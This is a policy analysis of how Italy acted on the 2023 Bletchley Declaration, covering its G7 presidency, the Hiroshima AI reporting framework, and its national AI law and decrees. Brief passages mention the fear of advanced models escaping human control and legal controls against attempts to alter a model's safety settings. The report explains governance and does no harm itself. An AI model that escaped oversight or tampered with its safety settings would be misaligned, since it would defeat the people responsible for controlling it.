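# Italy and the Bletchley Declaration: what it agreed to in 2023 and what it did afterwards

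## What Italy agreed to at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration is a short, non-binding statement on the risks of artificial intelligence. Twenty-eight countries, including Italy, and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Italy has since had several occasions to act on the declaration, including its presidency of the G7 group of large advanced democracies, which began two months later, and the national AI law it adopted in September 2025.

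About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The first day covered the risks of advanced AI and who should deal with them. On the second day, a group of leaders and developers discussed what to do together. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that the French president and the German chancellor did not attend, and that campaigners complained that they had too few places. Italy sent its enterprise minister, Adolfo Urso, on the first day and its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, on the second. Meloni was the only EU prime minister there, the news site Decode39 reported in *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead*.

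The summit's subject was "frontier AI". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition also includes narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities. Read literally, the standard is the level of November 2023, which a great many models have since reached. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and about models that escape human control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". One reason they gave for concern was that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict.

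### What the declaration asks of governments and of companies

The signatories "resolve" to work together, through existing international bodies, so that AI is safe and serves people. They also resolve to step up their cooperation on frontier risks and bring in more countries, to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, and to keep up a global dialogue while continuing that research. The text closes with the hope of meeting again in 2024.

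The declaration's most concrete material is a two-part agenda, introduced with the softer wording that the countries' work "will focus on" it. One part is to identify the risks that worry them all and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, kept up to date as models improve. The other is for each country to build its own risk-based policies. For this second part, the declaration lists ways of measuring what models can do, tools for safety testing, and "relevant public sector capability and scientific research". This last phrase is the closest the declaration comes to a request for governments to hire people and spend money.

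The signatories affirm that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, including through testing. But they only "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. The passage on national policies also mentions greater transparency by private developers. A government could read this as a reason to legislate, though signing did not commit it to do so.

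For Italy, part of the work was already under way in Brussels, where the EU was writing its AI Act. A note under the declaration counts international organisations as "countries" when they act within their own powers. The Act applies directly in every member state and sets duties according to how much risk an AI system carries. Its purpose, according to a dossier of the Italian Senate, is to promote trustworthy, human-centred AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Negotiations were still open on 29 November, when Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) described EU governments as split over foundation models, as general-purpose AI models were then called, with Spain wanting strict rules and a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy reportedly favouring "mandatory self-regulation". The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and the final text,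 Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024, according to the Italian government's *Relazione illustrativa*, the explanatory report on one of its later AI decrees.

When Italy agreed to build risk-based policies, EU membership was about to require them anyway. This makes the pledge easier to keep, but also makes keeping it weaker evidence that Bletchley changed anything. The parts of the declaration that EU law could not supply on its own, such as Italian public bodies with the skill to examine advanced models, are a better test of Bletchley's effect.

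### How much weight the declaration carries

The declaration is a political statement and creates no legal duty. It has no ratification clause, no deadlines, no reporting requirement and no body to check what signatories do. When New Zealand joined in October 2024, the UK government recorded this in a single line beneath the list of countries. In *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), the lawyer Eoghan O'Keeffe described the text as voluntary and without real "legislative teeth".

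The declaration's wording weakens the commitment further. On frontier risks, countries will "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They will collaborate on policy "as appropriate", while recognising that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that occurs twice. A government that did very little could claim that its circumstances required no more, and nothing in the text would prove it wrong.

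*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, gave its verdict under the line "Good optics, less substance" and complained of platitudes. That seems a fair description of the declaration's wording, but it is a less convincing argument that the countries should have held out for more. The signatories include the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, and they would have been much less likely to all sign a text with real obligations. One policymaker quoted in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, thought binding international rules on AI unlikely. Nobody can take Italy to court for ignoring the declaration, but it does provide a public standard against which anyone can compare Italy's record.

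### The testing statement and the scientific report

Two further agreements, with different participants, followed on 2 November. The one with fewer participants is a chair's statement that the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). It covers the EU, ten countries including Italy, and ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral AI. Eighteen of the declaration's signatories, including China, are not part of it. Taylor Wessing described this agreement too as non-binding.

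The participants agreed that frontier models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release, with attention to national security, public safety and harm to society. Developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that external evaluations also take place, but only for models "developed within their countries". None of the ten companies was Italian, so Italy had little to do under this commitment.

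Other parts of the statement fit Italy better. Governments plan, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public capability for testing and safety research. They also plan to share test results, where they can do so safely, with other countries where a model will be used. They plan to develop good practice together, exchange staff, collaborate on research, and move towards common testing methods and, in due course, common standards. A country that mostly uses models built elsewhere has a good deal to gain from this, since it would otherwise depend on the developers' own accounts of their products. It also needs some expertise of its own to interpret the results it receives. Under the statement, governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models used on their territory, wherever those models come from.

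The UK government's summary of the summit describes an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The statement itself is more cautious. Its participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments only "plan" to do most of what they offer. Meloni later went further than either text in the Italian government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), where she praised Bletchley for "the definition of agreed safety tests for enterprises". No such tests existed, as the participants had agreed that testing mattered and left the methods for later.

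Britain backed the statement by launching an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. It also offered to help other countries develop their own capability. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, announced an American institute at the summit. Neither Urso nor Meloni announced an Italian one in their reported remarks.

According to the chair, several participants suggested that the existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested requiring developers to prove certain models safe before releasing them, or having governments begin testing models during training. Participants deferred these ideas to later summits in South Korea and France. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, acknowledged that binding requirements would "likely be necessary", Cooley reported, but his government also said it would not rush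 to legislate.

The other agreement of 2 November had much broader support. All the countries represented agreed to back a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). That document lists the same countries as the declaration, plus Mexico. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work, and agreed to run the secretariat. Leading academics would write the report with advice from a panel of representatives of the participating countries. They would summarise existing research rather than produce new findings, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit. The project later became the International AI Safety Report.

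This required little of Italy beyond supporting the report and, if it wanted a say, sending someone competent to the panel. It is also one of the easiest Bletchley outcomes to verify, because one need only check whether the report came out and which countries have representatives on the panel.

### What Urso and Meloni said

Urso's speech on the first day went further than the declaration he was there to support. In the Italian quotations that Business24 published, he called for binding rules on "complex systems", pointing to President Biden's executive order of that week and to the EU's negotiations. He said the rules should ensure advance risk analysis, possible measures to reduce the risks, clear responsibilities for the parties involved, and respect for privacy and intellectual property. The reason he gave, which matches the declaration's, was that complex systems had already shown abilities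 that surprised their developers. He called Sunak's decision to set up a safety institute important and argued for global governance of the sector, so that innovation would not concentrate too much power in a few private organisations.

Urso said that Italy's G7 presidency would propose a "salto di qualità", a step up in quality, from the Hiroshima Process, but did not say what this would involve. The Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers that same week. His call for binding rules is in some tension with the joint paper on foundation models that Italy backed later in the month, although a minister could favour legal duties for AI systems in general and lighter rules for the models underneath them. In May 2024, Urso told an Italian Senate committee hearing that Bletchley was one of two key stages in the negotiations that shaped the AI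 Act (transcript, *Resoconto stenografico n. 12*, 2024). The summit had no formal part in EU lawmaking, so he was probably referring to political momentum.

Meloni's contribution on 2 November is known mainly from press accounts. The notices that the Italian government (2023) posted that day record her attendance and a meeting with Sunak but do not include the text of a speech. One of them, *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023), confirms that AI would be a central theme of Italy's G7 presidency. The UK government's account of the meeting, *PM meeting with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni* (2023), adds that Sunak offered support for Italy's AI agenda.

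Meloni's other, more specific promise was that Italy would hold an international conference in Rome on artificial intelligence and work during its G7 presidency. *Il mio canto libero* (2023), in the Italian labour policy bulletin Bollettino ADAPT, quotes her as inviting scholars, managers and experts from around the world to discuss how to make AI help workers rather than replace them. She described AI centred on and controlled by human beings as the government's top priority for the coming years. The date and venue would come later, according to *Italy to host 1st G7 summit on AI in 2024* (2023), a wire story in Realnews Magazine. Meloni repeated the plan to a committee of ministers the following week. In January 2024, Reuters' *Africa, AI to be key G7 issues for Italy, Meloni says* reported that she still wanted a special session on AI before the G7 leaders met in June.

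Meloni emphasised jobs, but the declaration mentions employment only in passing, as one of the areas of daily life where AI is already in use. Its agenda is about the dangers of the most capable models. Il Globo quotes Meloni warning about these too, saying that language models could help people produce weapons, cause biological harm or mount cyber-attacks. But the one event she promised was about the labour market, so Italy could keep its most specific promise without doing anything about frontier safety.

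### Five undertakings to check

Taken together, the texts and the speeches leave five undertakings against which to judge what Italy did next.

1. In the declaration, Italy agreed to build risk-based policies that cover the safety of frontier AI, including public bodies with relevant expertise.
2. Also in the declaration, it agreed to help build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, by supporting an international research network and continuing to cooperate with other countries. Support for the "State of the Science" report follows from this.
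3. In the testing statement, it planned to invest in public capability for testing advanced models, as its circumstances allowed, and to work with other governments on shared methods and results.
4. On its own account, it promised to make AI a central theme of its 2024 G7 presidency and to take the Hiroshima Process a step further.
5. Meloni promised an international conference in Rome on AI and work during that presidency.

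## Italy's G7 presidency and the Hiroshima reporting framework

When Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024, it inherited the Hiroshima Process from Japan, which had launched it at the G7 summit in May 2023. G7 leaders had already issued the main texts on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration: a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, lists 11 voluntary actions in the code. These include identifying risks, watching for vulnerabilities after release, reporting publicly, sharing information, securing systems and carrying out safety research.

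The code covers much of what the Bletchley signatories encouraged developers to do, in more detail. But a company could endorse it without showing anyone what it had done as a result. Companies had no common reporting form, and no public body collected reports. Italy's presidency set out to fill that gap. This part of its G7 work bears most directly on frontier AI.

### What the 2024 meetings agreed

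The G7's industry and digital ministers met in Verona on 14 March and in Trento the next day. Adolfo Urso chaired the first day, and Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation, chaired the second. Most of what they agreed concerned industry and the use of AI. The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024) lists a report on how small firms adopt AI, cooperation on quantum technology and a contact group on semiconductors. Italy also promised a toolkit for AI in the public sector, according to *G7* (2024) by its Department for Digital Transformation. The commitment that mattered for frontier AI was in an annex, where the ministers undertook to introduce "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct", as CAIDP quotes it. They gave the work to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

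The leaders met in Apulia, in southern Italy, from 13 to 15 June. Pope Francis and Giorgia Meloni gave the opening addresses at a session on AI, energy, Africa and the Mediterranean, according to the Italian government's *G7 Summit* (2024). Davies (2024), in *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*, saw the Pope's invitation as a sign of how important AI was to Meloni, and linked it to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Holy See initiative of 2020. Business24 reported that at her closing press conference Meloni credited the Pope with contributing to the idea of "algorethics", the ethics of algorithms, and said the focus was on AI's effect on work and on millions of workers.

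The Pope's address was not binding, but the leaders also made commitments. They reaffirmed that the G7 would work with the OECD to develop a reporting framework for the code. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 Apulia Declaration including measures regarding artificial intelligence* reports that they agreed to deepen coordination between their institutes, which matters most to countries that have such institutes. They also promised to try to ensure that AI promotes inclusion and equal opportunities at work.

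The labour ministers took up that last subject in Cagliari in September. The Italian news agency ANSA reported that their declaration was largely optimistic, stating that safe and trustworthy AI could raise productivity, improve working conditions, create good jobs and ease labour shortages. The declaration did not directly concern the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley.

Digital ministers met again on 15 October at Cernobbio, near Como. They discussed a trial of the reporting framework and committed to advancing it by the end of the year. They also presented new tools for the public sector. *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting’s Joint Statement*, from Italy's Department for Digital Transformation, counted these tools among the presidency's main achievements. In *The G7 and AI Governance*, a paper for the Italian think tank IAI, Maremonti (2024) concluded that the presidency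 had given impetus to international cooperation on AI regulation. That is fair, but most of the year's output was about adopting AI and AI's effect on jobs.

### The conference that Meloni promised

There is no clear evidence that the Rome conference on AI and work, which Meloni promised at Bletchley, took place in the form she described, though several events partly match. On 12 March 2024, the Italian Embassy in Washington (2024) held a symposium on AI and the labour market with guests from the White House and OpenAI. The subject and type of guests fit her description, but the symposium was not in Rome. The Cagliari meeting was about work, but it was a meeting of ministers. Urso brought G7 ministers to Rome on 10 October, but the G7 (2024) summary describes a discussion of industrial competitiveness and digital innovation.

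Rome also hosted an OECD forum on well-being that November, with a roundtable on what AI might do for inclusiveness and sustainability. 9colonne's *When machines replace the mind* reports that Meloni sent a message to a conference called "AI and Work: Governing Transformation, Multiplying Opportunities", warning of obsolete workers and a shrinking middle class. The conference's title closely matches her promise, but it is unclear whether the event was connected with the G7 presidency. Although Italy gave the subject attention in 2024, it remains unconfirmed whether the promised conference took place.

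### Italy's compliance score

Italy scored well for keeping the promises made at the 2024 G7 summit in Apulia, but the score is weak evidence about AI safety. It comes from the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto. The group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assesses 20 commitments selected from the summit's 469. Each G7 member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure, and its overall score is the average. Italy had 17 full marks and three partial ones, for an average of +0.85. The group converts this to 93%, on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%. Italy came fifth of eight, counting the EU, just above the average of 92%.

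Only one of the 20 commitments was about AI, and it concerned equal opportunities at work. Italy scored 0 on it in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2025) and +1 in the final version. Full marks require at least four "strong actions", such as retraining programmes or funded research, and attending meetings counts as weak. But the evidence that Rudolph and MacKellar list for Italy includes many meetings, among them Meloni's talks with Microsoft's president about investment and with the president of the United Arab Emirates about data centres, neither of which had much to do with equal opportunities at work. The researchers did not score the leaders' commitment to the reporting framework.

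### How the reporting framework works

The design work began with the mandate from Trento. Under Italy's presidency, a working group of G7 digital officials oversaw a draft that the OECD helped write, with advice from business, universities and civil society. Some of that advice came from the companies the framework was meant to cover. Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, wrote in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) that the OECD was "informed by leading AI developers".

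Between July and September 2024, 20 organisations from ten countries tested the draft. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists every G7 country except Italy and France among the ten. The OECD then worked on shortening the text, avoiding overlap with other reporting schemes and building an online form. It opened the framework on 7 February 2025, when Canada held the G7 presidency, and partnered with the French government for the launch event. Rudolph and MacKellar credit the Italian government with launching the system at the OECD on 18 February, but it had launched 11 days earlier.

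Italy contributed earlier and less visibly, by making monitoring a priority, obtaining the mandate and the leaders' backing, and having the framework drafted and tested within the year. Japan's presidency had produced the code, and the OECD built the reporting system and runs it. In December 2025, G7 ministers described the framework as "developed under Italy's 2024 Presidency", according to CAIDP. The framework fulfilled Urso's promise to take the Hiroshima Process a step further.

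Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Italian companies therefore qualify. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, explain. The sections cover:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
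2. managing risks and securing information;
3. publishing information about advanced AI systems;
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
6. research on safety and on risks to society;
7. benefits for people and the world.

Whoever submits a report must attest that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff then check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. The OECD publishes each report in full on its website and lists the organisation under a Hiroshima "brand", which it says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

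The only penalty is removal from that list, which can happen if an organisation goes more than a year without submitting a new report, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate information or acts contrary to what it reported. But because the OECD does not verify the content, it would probably learn of a false answer only if a journalist, researcher or employee exposed it.

### What one company's answers reveal

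The American developer Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was among the first to report. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first question, on how the organisation defines and classifies risks, with a single sentence directing the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on the company's website. The report refers the reader to another section of the same site for how Anthropic tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. Anthropic answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks.

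In the first reference, Anthropic says it has set "capability thresholds" for catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company commits to stronger security and tighter safeguards on a model's use when the model reaches a threshold. In an archived copy of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic also describes two private programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, one for model safety and one for security.

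In the report's section on risk evaluation, Anthropic does not say which tests it ran, how close any model came to a threshold, or what an outside evaluator concluded. Elsewhere in the report, it refers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its technical account of that model, and says that its public documents include evaluation results. Readers can therefore learn more, but only by looking outside the framework and relying on what the company has chosen to publish. Anthropic can also revise those web pages later, which makes it hard to compare one year with the next. It still followed the rules, since it answered the questions and supplied the references.

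### What the first reports were worth

The OECD published reports from 19 organisations in April 2025, and the first round eventually included 25. The OECD's analysis that September drew on 20 of them. The OECD (2025) found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and that approaches to identifying risks varied widely. The organisations reported on themselves, so these findings are better evidence of what companies consider good practice than of how safe their models are.

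Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, while ten mixed these with details of particular models, so it is often unclear whether two answers are about the same kind of thing. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. These problems are partly due to the questionnaire, since many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. Large model developers, which face the most scrutiny and have the resources to give full answers, were sometimes less specific than smaller firms.

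CAIDP welcomed the first reports but objects to the voluntary approach itself. In June 2025 it told the G7 that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and called for enforceable law. The criticism is right about the framework's limits, because a developer with something to hide can decline to report, or report in generalities, with almost no consequences.

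The framework's defenders can reply that an undemanding scheme attracts organisations that a strict one would put off. It also gives customers and researchers public answers to a common set of questions, which they did not have before. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can also help the organisation itself by exposing gaps and clarifying who is responsible for what. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations and met objections when they suggested ranking or scoring the reports. Companies might well be less willing to take part if the reports exposed their weaknesses.

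Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports meet a minimum level of detail, include more figures, and state clearly which parts an independent auditor has checked. They also suggest that governments reward good reports when buying or funding AI. For now, the framework makes companies' descriptions of their own safety work easier to find, but a government that needs to know whether a model is dangerous still has to test it or rely on someone who has.

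### Who has reported, and who has not

On 28 May 2026, under France's G7 presidency, the OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework. It has a simpler form, with separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI. It also covers agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations, many of them small companies, pledged to complete it.

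By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 35 of them submitted in 2026. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all reported a second time. Nine of the 25 first-round participants, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not, and France's Mistral AI had pledged a report that was not yet listed. The total is a poor measure of progress on frontier safety because the framework is now open to almost anyone who works with AI, and its participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school.

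None of the 44 organisations is listed as Italian. Few Italian companies would have had much to report when the framework was mainly for developers of advanced models, but that explanation is weaker now that the framework is also open to small firms and ordinary users of AI. France also had no organisation in the first round, but ten French organisations reported during France's presidency year.

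## Law 132/2025 and the decrees that put it into effect

Companies don't have to follow the Hiroshima code or report on it, but Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law, is binding. The law gave Italy its best opportunity to write the risk-based policies it had agreed to at Bletchley Park. The government introduced the bill in 2024. The Senate's side-by-side text shows that the Chamber of Deputies changed the version the Senate had first passed, so the bill went back to the Senate, which gave its final approval on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55. The law took effect on 10 October.

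Much of the law consists of general principles and instructions to the government to write detailed rules within twelve months. The government wrote these rules in two legislative decrees, which have the force of law and must stay within limits set by parliament. Decree 160/2026, on police use of AI and on criminal and civil liability, took effect on 30 September 2026. Decree 179/2026, mainly on the supervisory authorities and their powers, took effect on 23 October. The government had adopted it on 7 October, three days before its mandate to issue the decrees was due to expire.

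### What the EU had settled and what Italy added

The AI Act, which applies directly in Italy, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk systems, whose purposes it treats as dangerous to health, safety or rights. The European Commission enforces the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states cannot change these rules, but they must name supervisory authorities, give them powers, set up a procedure for fines and provide a test environment. They can also decide, within limits, whether to let the police identify people by their faces in real time. Criminal law and many questions of compensation remain national matters.

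Italy chose not to add obligations for the most advanced models. Article 1(2) of the law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), requires it to be interpreted and applied in line with the EU AI Act. Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations beyond those in the Act for AI systems or general-purpose AI models.

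This makes some of the law's stronger principles hard to enforce. Article 3 calls for human oversight, prevention of harm, transparency and explainability. It also makes cybersecurity an "essential precondition" throughout the life of a general-purpose model, with specific controls against attempts to alter the model's behaviour or safety settings. These risks are close to those that worried the Bletchley signatories. But if an Italian authority tried to enforce one of these principles against a developer, the developer could reply that the Act contains no such duty and that article 3(5) rules out any duty beyond those in the Act. The principles may still influence how judges read unclear rules.

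Article 6 exempts national security work from the law. The exemption covers the intelligence services, the armed forces' national defence work, police work against certain crimes that threaten national security, and the National Cybersecurity Agency's (ACN) work to protect national security in cyberspace. All of them must still respect constitutional rights and must not use AI to undermine democratic debate. If ACN examined a frontier AI model's usefulness for cyber-attacks as part of its national security work, the law's ordinary rules would not apply.

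The law's clearest addition is a new crime, article 612-quater of the criminal code. It applies to anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without that person's consent, images, video or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that could pass as genuine. This harm is real, but causing it does not require a frontier model. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but they can act without one if the victim is legally incapable through age or illness, or is a public authority targeted because of its functions. The crime took effect with the law, while most of the provisions discussed below had to wait for a decree.

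### A billion euros for companies and no new money for supervisors

Article 23 authorises up to €1 billion of investment in companies working in AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications, but sets none of it aside for safety testing. The money comes from an existing public venture capital fund and buys shares or similar stakes in small innovative firms and in larger ones that might become "national technology champions".

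The law gave the authorities that supervise AI no extra money. Article 27 rules out any new public spending except €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI experiments in the foreign ministry's services. The Italian government (2026) repeated the restriction in its technical report on the June draft of decree 179, saying that the authorities must do their new work with the staff, equipment and money they already have.

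ACN can move people from other tasks, and it may receive more through the ordinary budget. But a government that expected its agencies to build the expertise mentioned in the declaration would normally pay for it. The comparison with the €1 billion is a little unfair, since an investment may earn its money back, unlike spending on supervisors' salaries. Even so, the law makes it fairly clear that Italy was readier to fund investment than supervision.

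### Who supervises what

Law 132/2025 named the authorities and decree 179/2026 sets out their powers. The EU's deadline for naming them was 2 August 2025, so Italy was about two months late. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) describes the division of work as follows:

- ACN is the general market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems in use or on sale, and Italy's single point of contact for the EU.
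- The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems.
- The Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance supervisor IVASS oversee high-risk systems in their own sectors.
- The data protection authority, known as the Garante, oversees sensitive uses such as biometrics, emotion recognition and the administration of justice.

The law required the government to give the market surveillance authority power to demand information from suppliers, to inspect them remotely or in person (without notice if necessary), and to check trials of high-risk systems in real conditions. The authorities can also impose the fines in the AI Act. For most breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, the Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

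AgID and ACN jointly run the test environments, where companies can develop AI systems under supervision and check whether the systems comply with the law. The two agencies consult the defence ministry about systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry about systems for the courts. These environments help companies build lawful products, unlike the tests for dangerous capabilities that governments discussed at Bletchley.

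Decree 179 also deals with training, employment and trade secrets. None of the four supervisory roles covers general-purpose models as such, because the Act leaves those to the Commission. ACN may encounter such a model inside a high-risk product, but it is not generally responsible for examining what the most capable models can do.

### The new crime and the new rights to compensation

Decree 160/2026 goes further beyond the AI Act than anything else in the package. Its main criminal provision, article 437-bis of the criminal code, punishes people who fail to adopt the technical safety measures or human oversight required for a high-risk system, if this puts life or safety in danger. It also punishes people who unlawfully alter such a system. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) gives the prison terms:

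| Conduct | Basic penalty | If state security is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting required measures | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Unlawfully altering a high-risk system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

The first offence applies when there is danger, even if nobody is hurt. Under Italy's 2001 law on the responsibility of organisations, a company or other body can also be liable for this crime and for the deepfake crime. Mingo (2026), in *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*, explains that someone in the organisation must have committed the crime in its interest or to its advantage, for example by saving money on safety checks or rushing a product to market. An organisation that contracts the technical work out to a supplier is not automatically protected.

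Parliament's mandate allowed an offence covering AI systems in general, but the final article covers only high-risk ones. A general-purpose model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful, so a developer that released one without testing whether it could help someone make a weapon would probably not commit this crime, however dangerous the model was.

The civil rules help injured people prove what caused their harm. Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026) explains that an injured person can ask the judge for access to technical documents, including those on risk management and human oversight. If the other side disobeys an order to provide them, the judge can consider this when deciding whether the allegations are true. The decree also creates a presumption that a breach of the rules caused the harm. According to NT+ Diritto, the injured person can sue in a court near home and claim directly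 from the defendant's insurer.

These advantages are substantial because an outsider can rarely show how an AI system reached a particular result, and the defendant usually holds the evidence.

### An example from an emergency department

Suppose that in 2029, when all the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems should apply, a hospital uses AI to decide how urgently to treat each patient who arrives. The Act classes emergency triage as high-risk. The hospital is short of staff and stops having trained people check the results. The system gives low priority to a patient who is having a heart attack, and the delay causes lasting damage.

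Under the Act, the supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the hospital has to assign competent people to do so. ACN would investigate whether they had met those duties. If the software is also a medical device, the Act by default gives this job to the authority that supervises such devices. The Garante could investigate how the patient's data was used. AgID would be involved only if there were doubts about the body that certified the system. A public prosecutor would handle any crime.

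The patient has a right under article 7 of Law 132/2025 to know that the hospital used AI, and the case may begin when the patient learns this. The patient could then ask a judge to order the hospital and the supplier to hand over their documents on risk management and oversight. These might show that the supplier's instructions required a trained member of staff to confirm each result and that nobody did. If the patient proved that breach, the court would presume that it caused the harm. The hospital would probably try to show that the harm had another cause, such as the patient arriving too late for treatment to help.

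Whoever was responsible for the missing oversight could face one to five years in prison under article 437-bis, and the ordinary law on negligent injury could also apply. If managers had removed the checks to save money, a private hospital might also be liable as an organisation. A public hospital might not, because the 2001 law exempts the state and public bodies that do not engage in economic activity.

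### How the EU's postponement changes the answer

If the same thing happened in December 2026, the patient would have a much weaker case, because an EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The date for triage software depends on whether it counts as a medical device.

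Article 437-bis, in force since 30 September 2026, punishes failure to take the measures that the rules require for high-risk systems. On its face, this offence has little to apply to for more than a year. Until the EU duties apply, a defendant can argue that the rules did not yet require any measures, and Italian courts may not extend a criminal offence to conduct outside its terms. The presumption of causation is similarly limited because it depends on a breach. The right to see documents is also less useful, since a supplier may not yet have had to write them. The decree's transitional provisions could qualify this reading.

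The patient would still have some protection. Article 7 of Law 132/2025 already reserves decisions about prevention, diagnosis, care and treatment to medical professionals, and requires periodic checks on AI systems in healthcare. A hospital that let software decide alone would struggle to show that it had complied. But the article sets no penalty, and the hospital could try to use article 3(5) against any duty that went beyond the Act. Ordinary medical negligence law also applies, with or without AI. The preamble to the June draft, the Italian government's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), cites the civil code's articles on dangerous activities and on things in a person's custody, which put much of the burden of proof on the defendant. The patient's lawyer might rely on either article today, but a court would have to accept that it applies to software.

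The government gave decree 160 its final approval on 4 August 2026, eight days after the postponement took effect, so it knew that the main duties behind the new crime would not apply for some time. It could not easily have imposed them earlier by itself, because national duties of that kind would have conflicted with both the EU's timetable and article 3(5) of its own law. The government can fairly say that suppliers and hospitals now know what consequences they will face once the duties apply.

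### The objections

Critics of the package have concentrated on police powers, the vagueness of the new crime and the independence of the supervisors.

Decree 160 lets the police use real-time biometric identification, with judicial authorisation, to find fugitives and people they have sufficient grounds to suspect of certain crimes. At some places and events, organisers can link images of people's faces to the identity details on their tickets, so that the police can use facial recognition if a crime occurs. The system deletes the data after seven days. The decree also bans building biometric databases by mass collection from the web. When the decrees were still drafts, Padella (2026) warned in *AI Act all'italiana* that such tools could become a "cage for fundamental rights" without effective judicial control. The police union SIAP (2026), by contrast, described the approved rules as being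 about human responsibility and limits on biometrics. The final text's requirement of judicial authorisation for real-time identification answers part of Padella's objection, but only actual cases will show how closely judges examine the requests.

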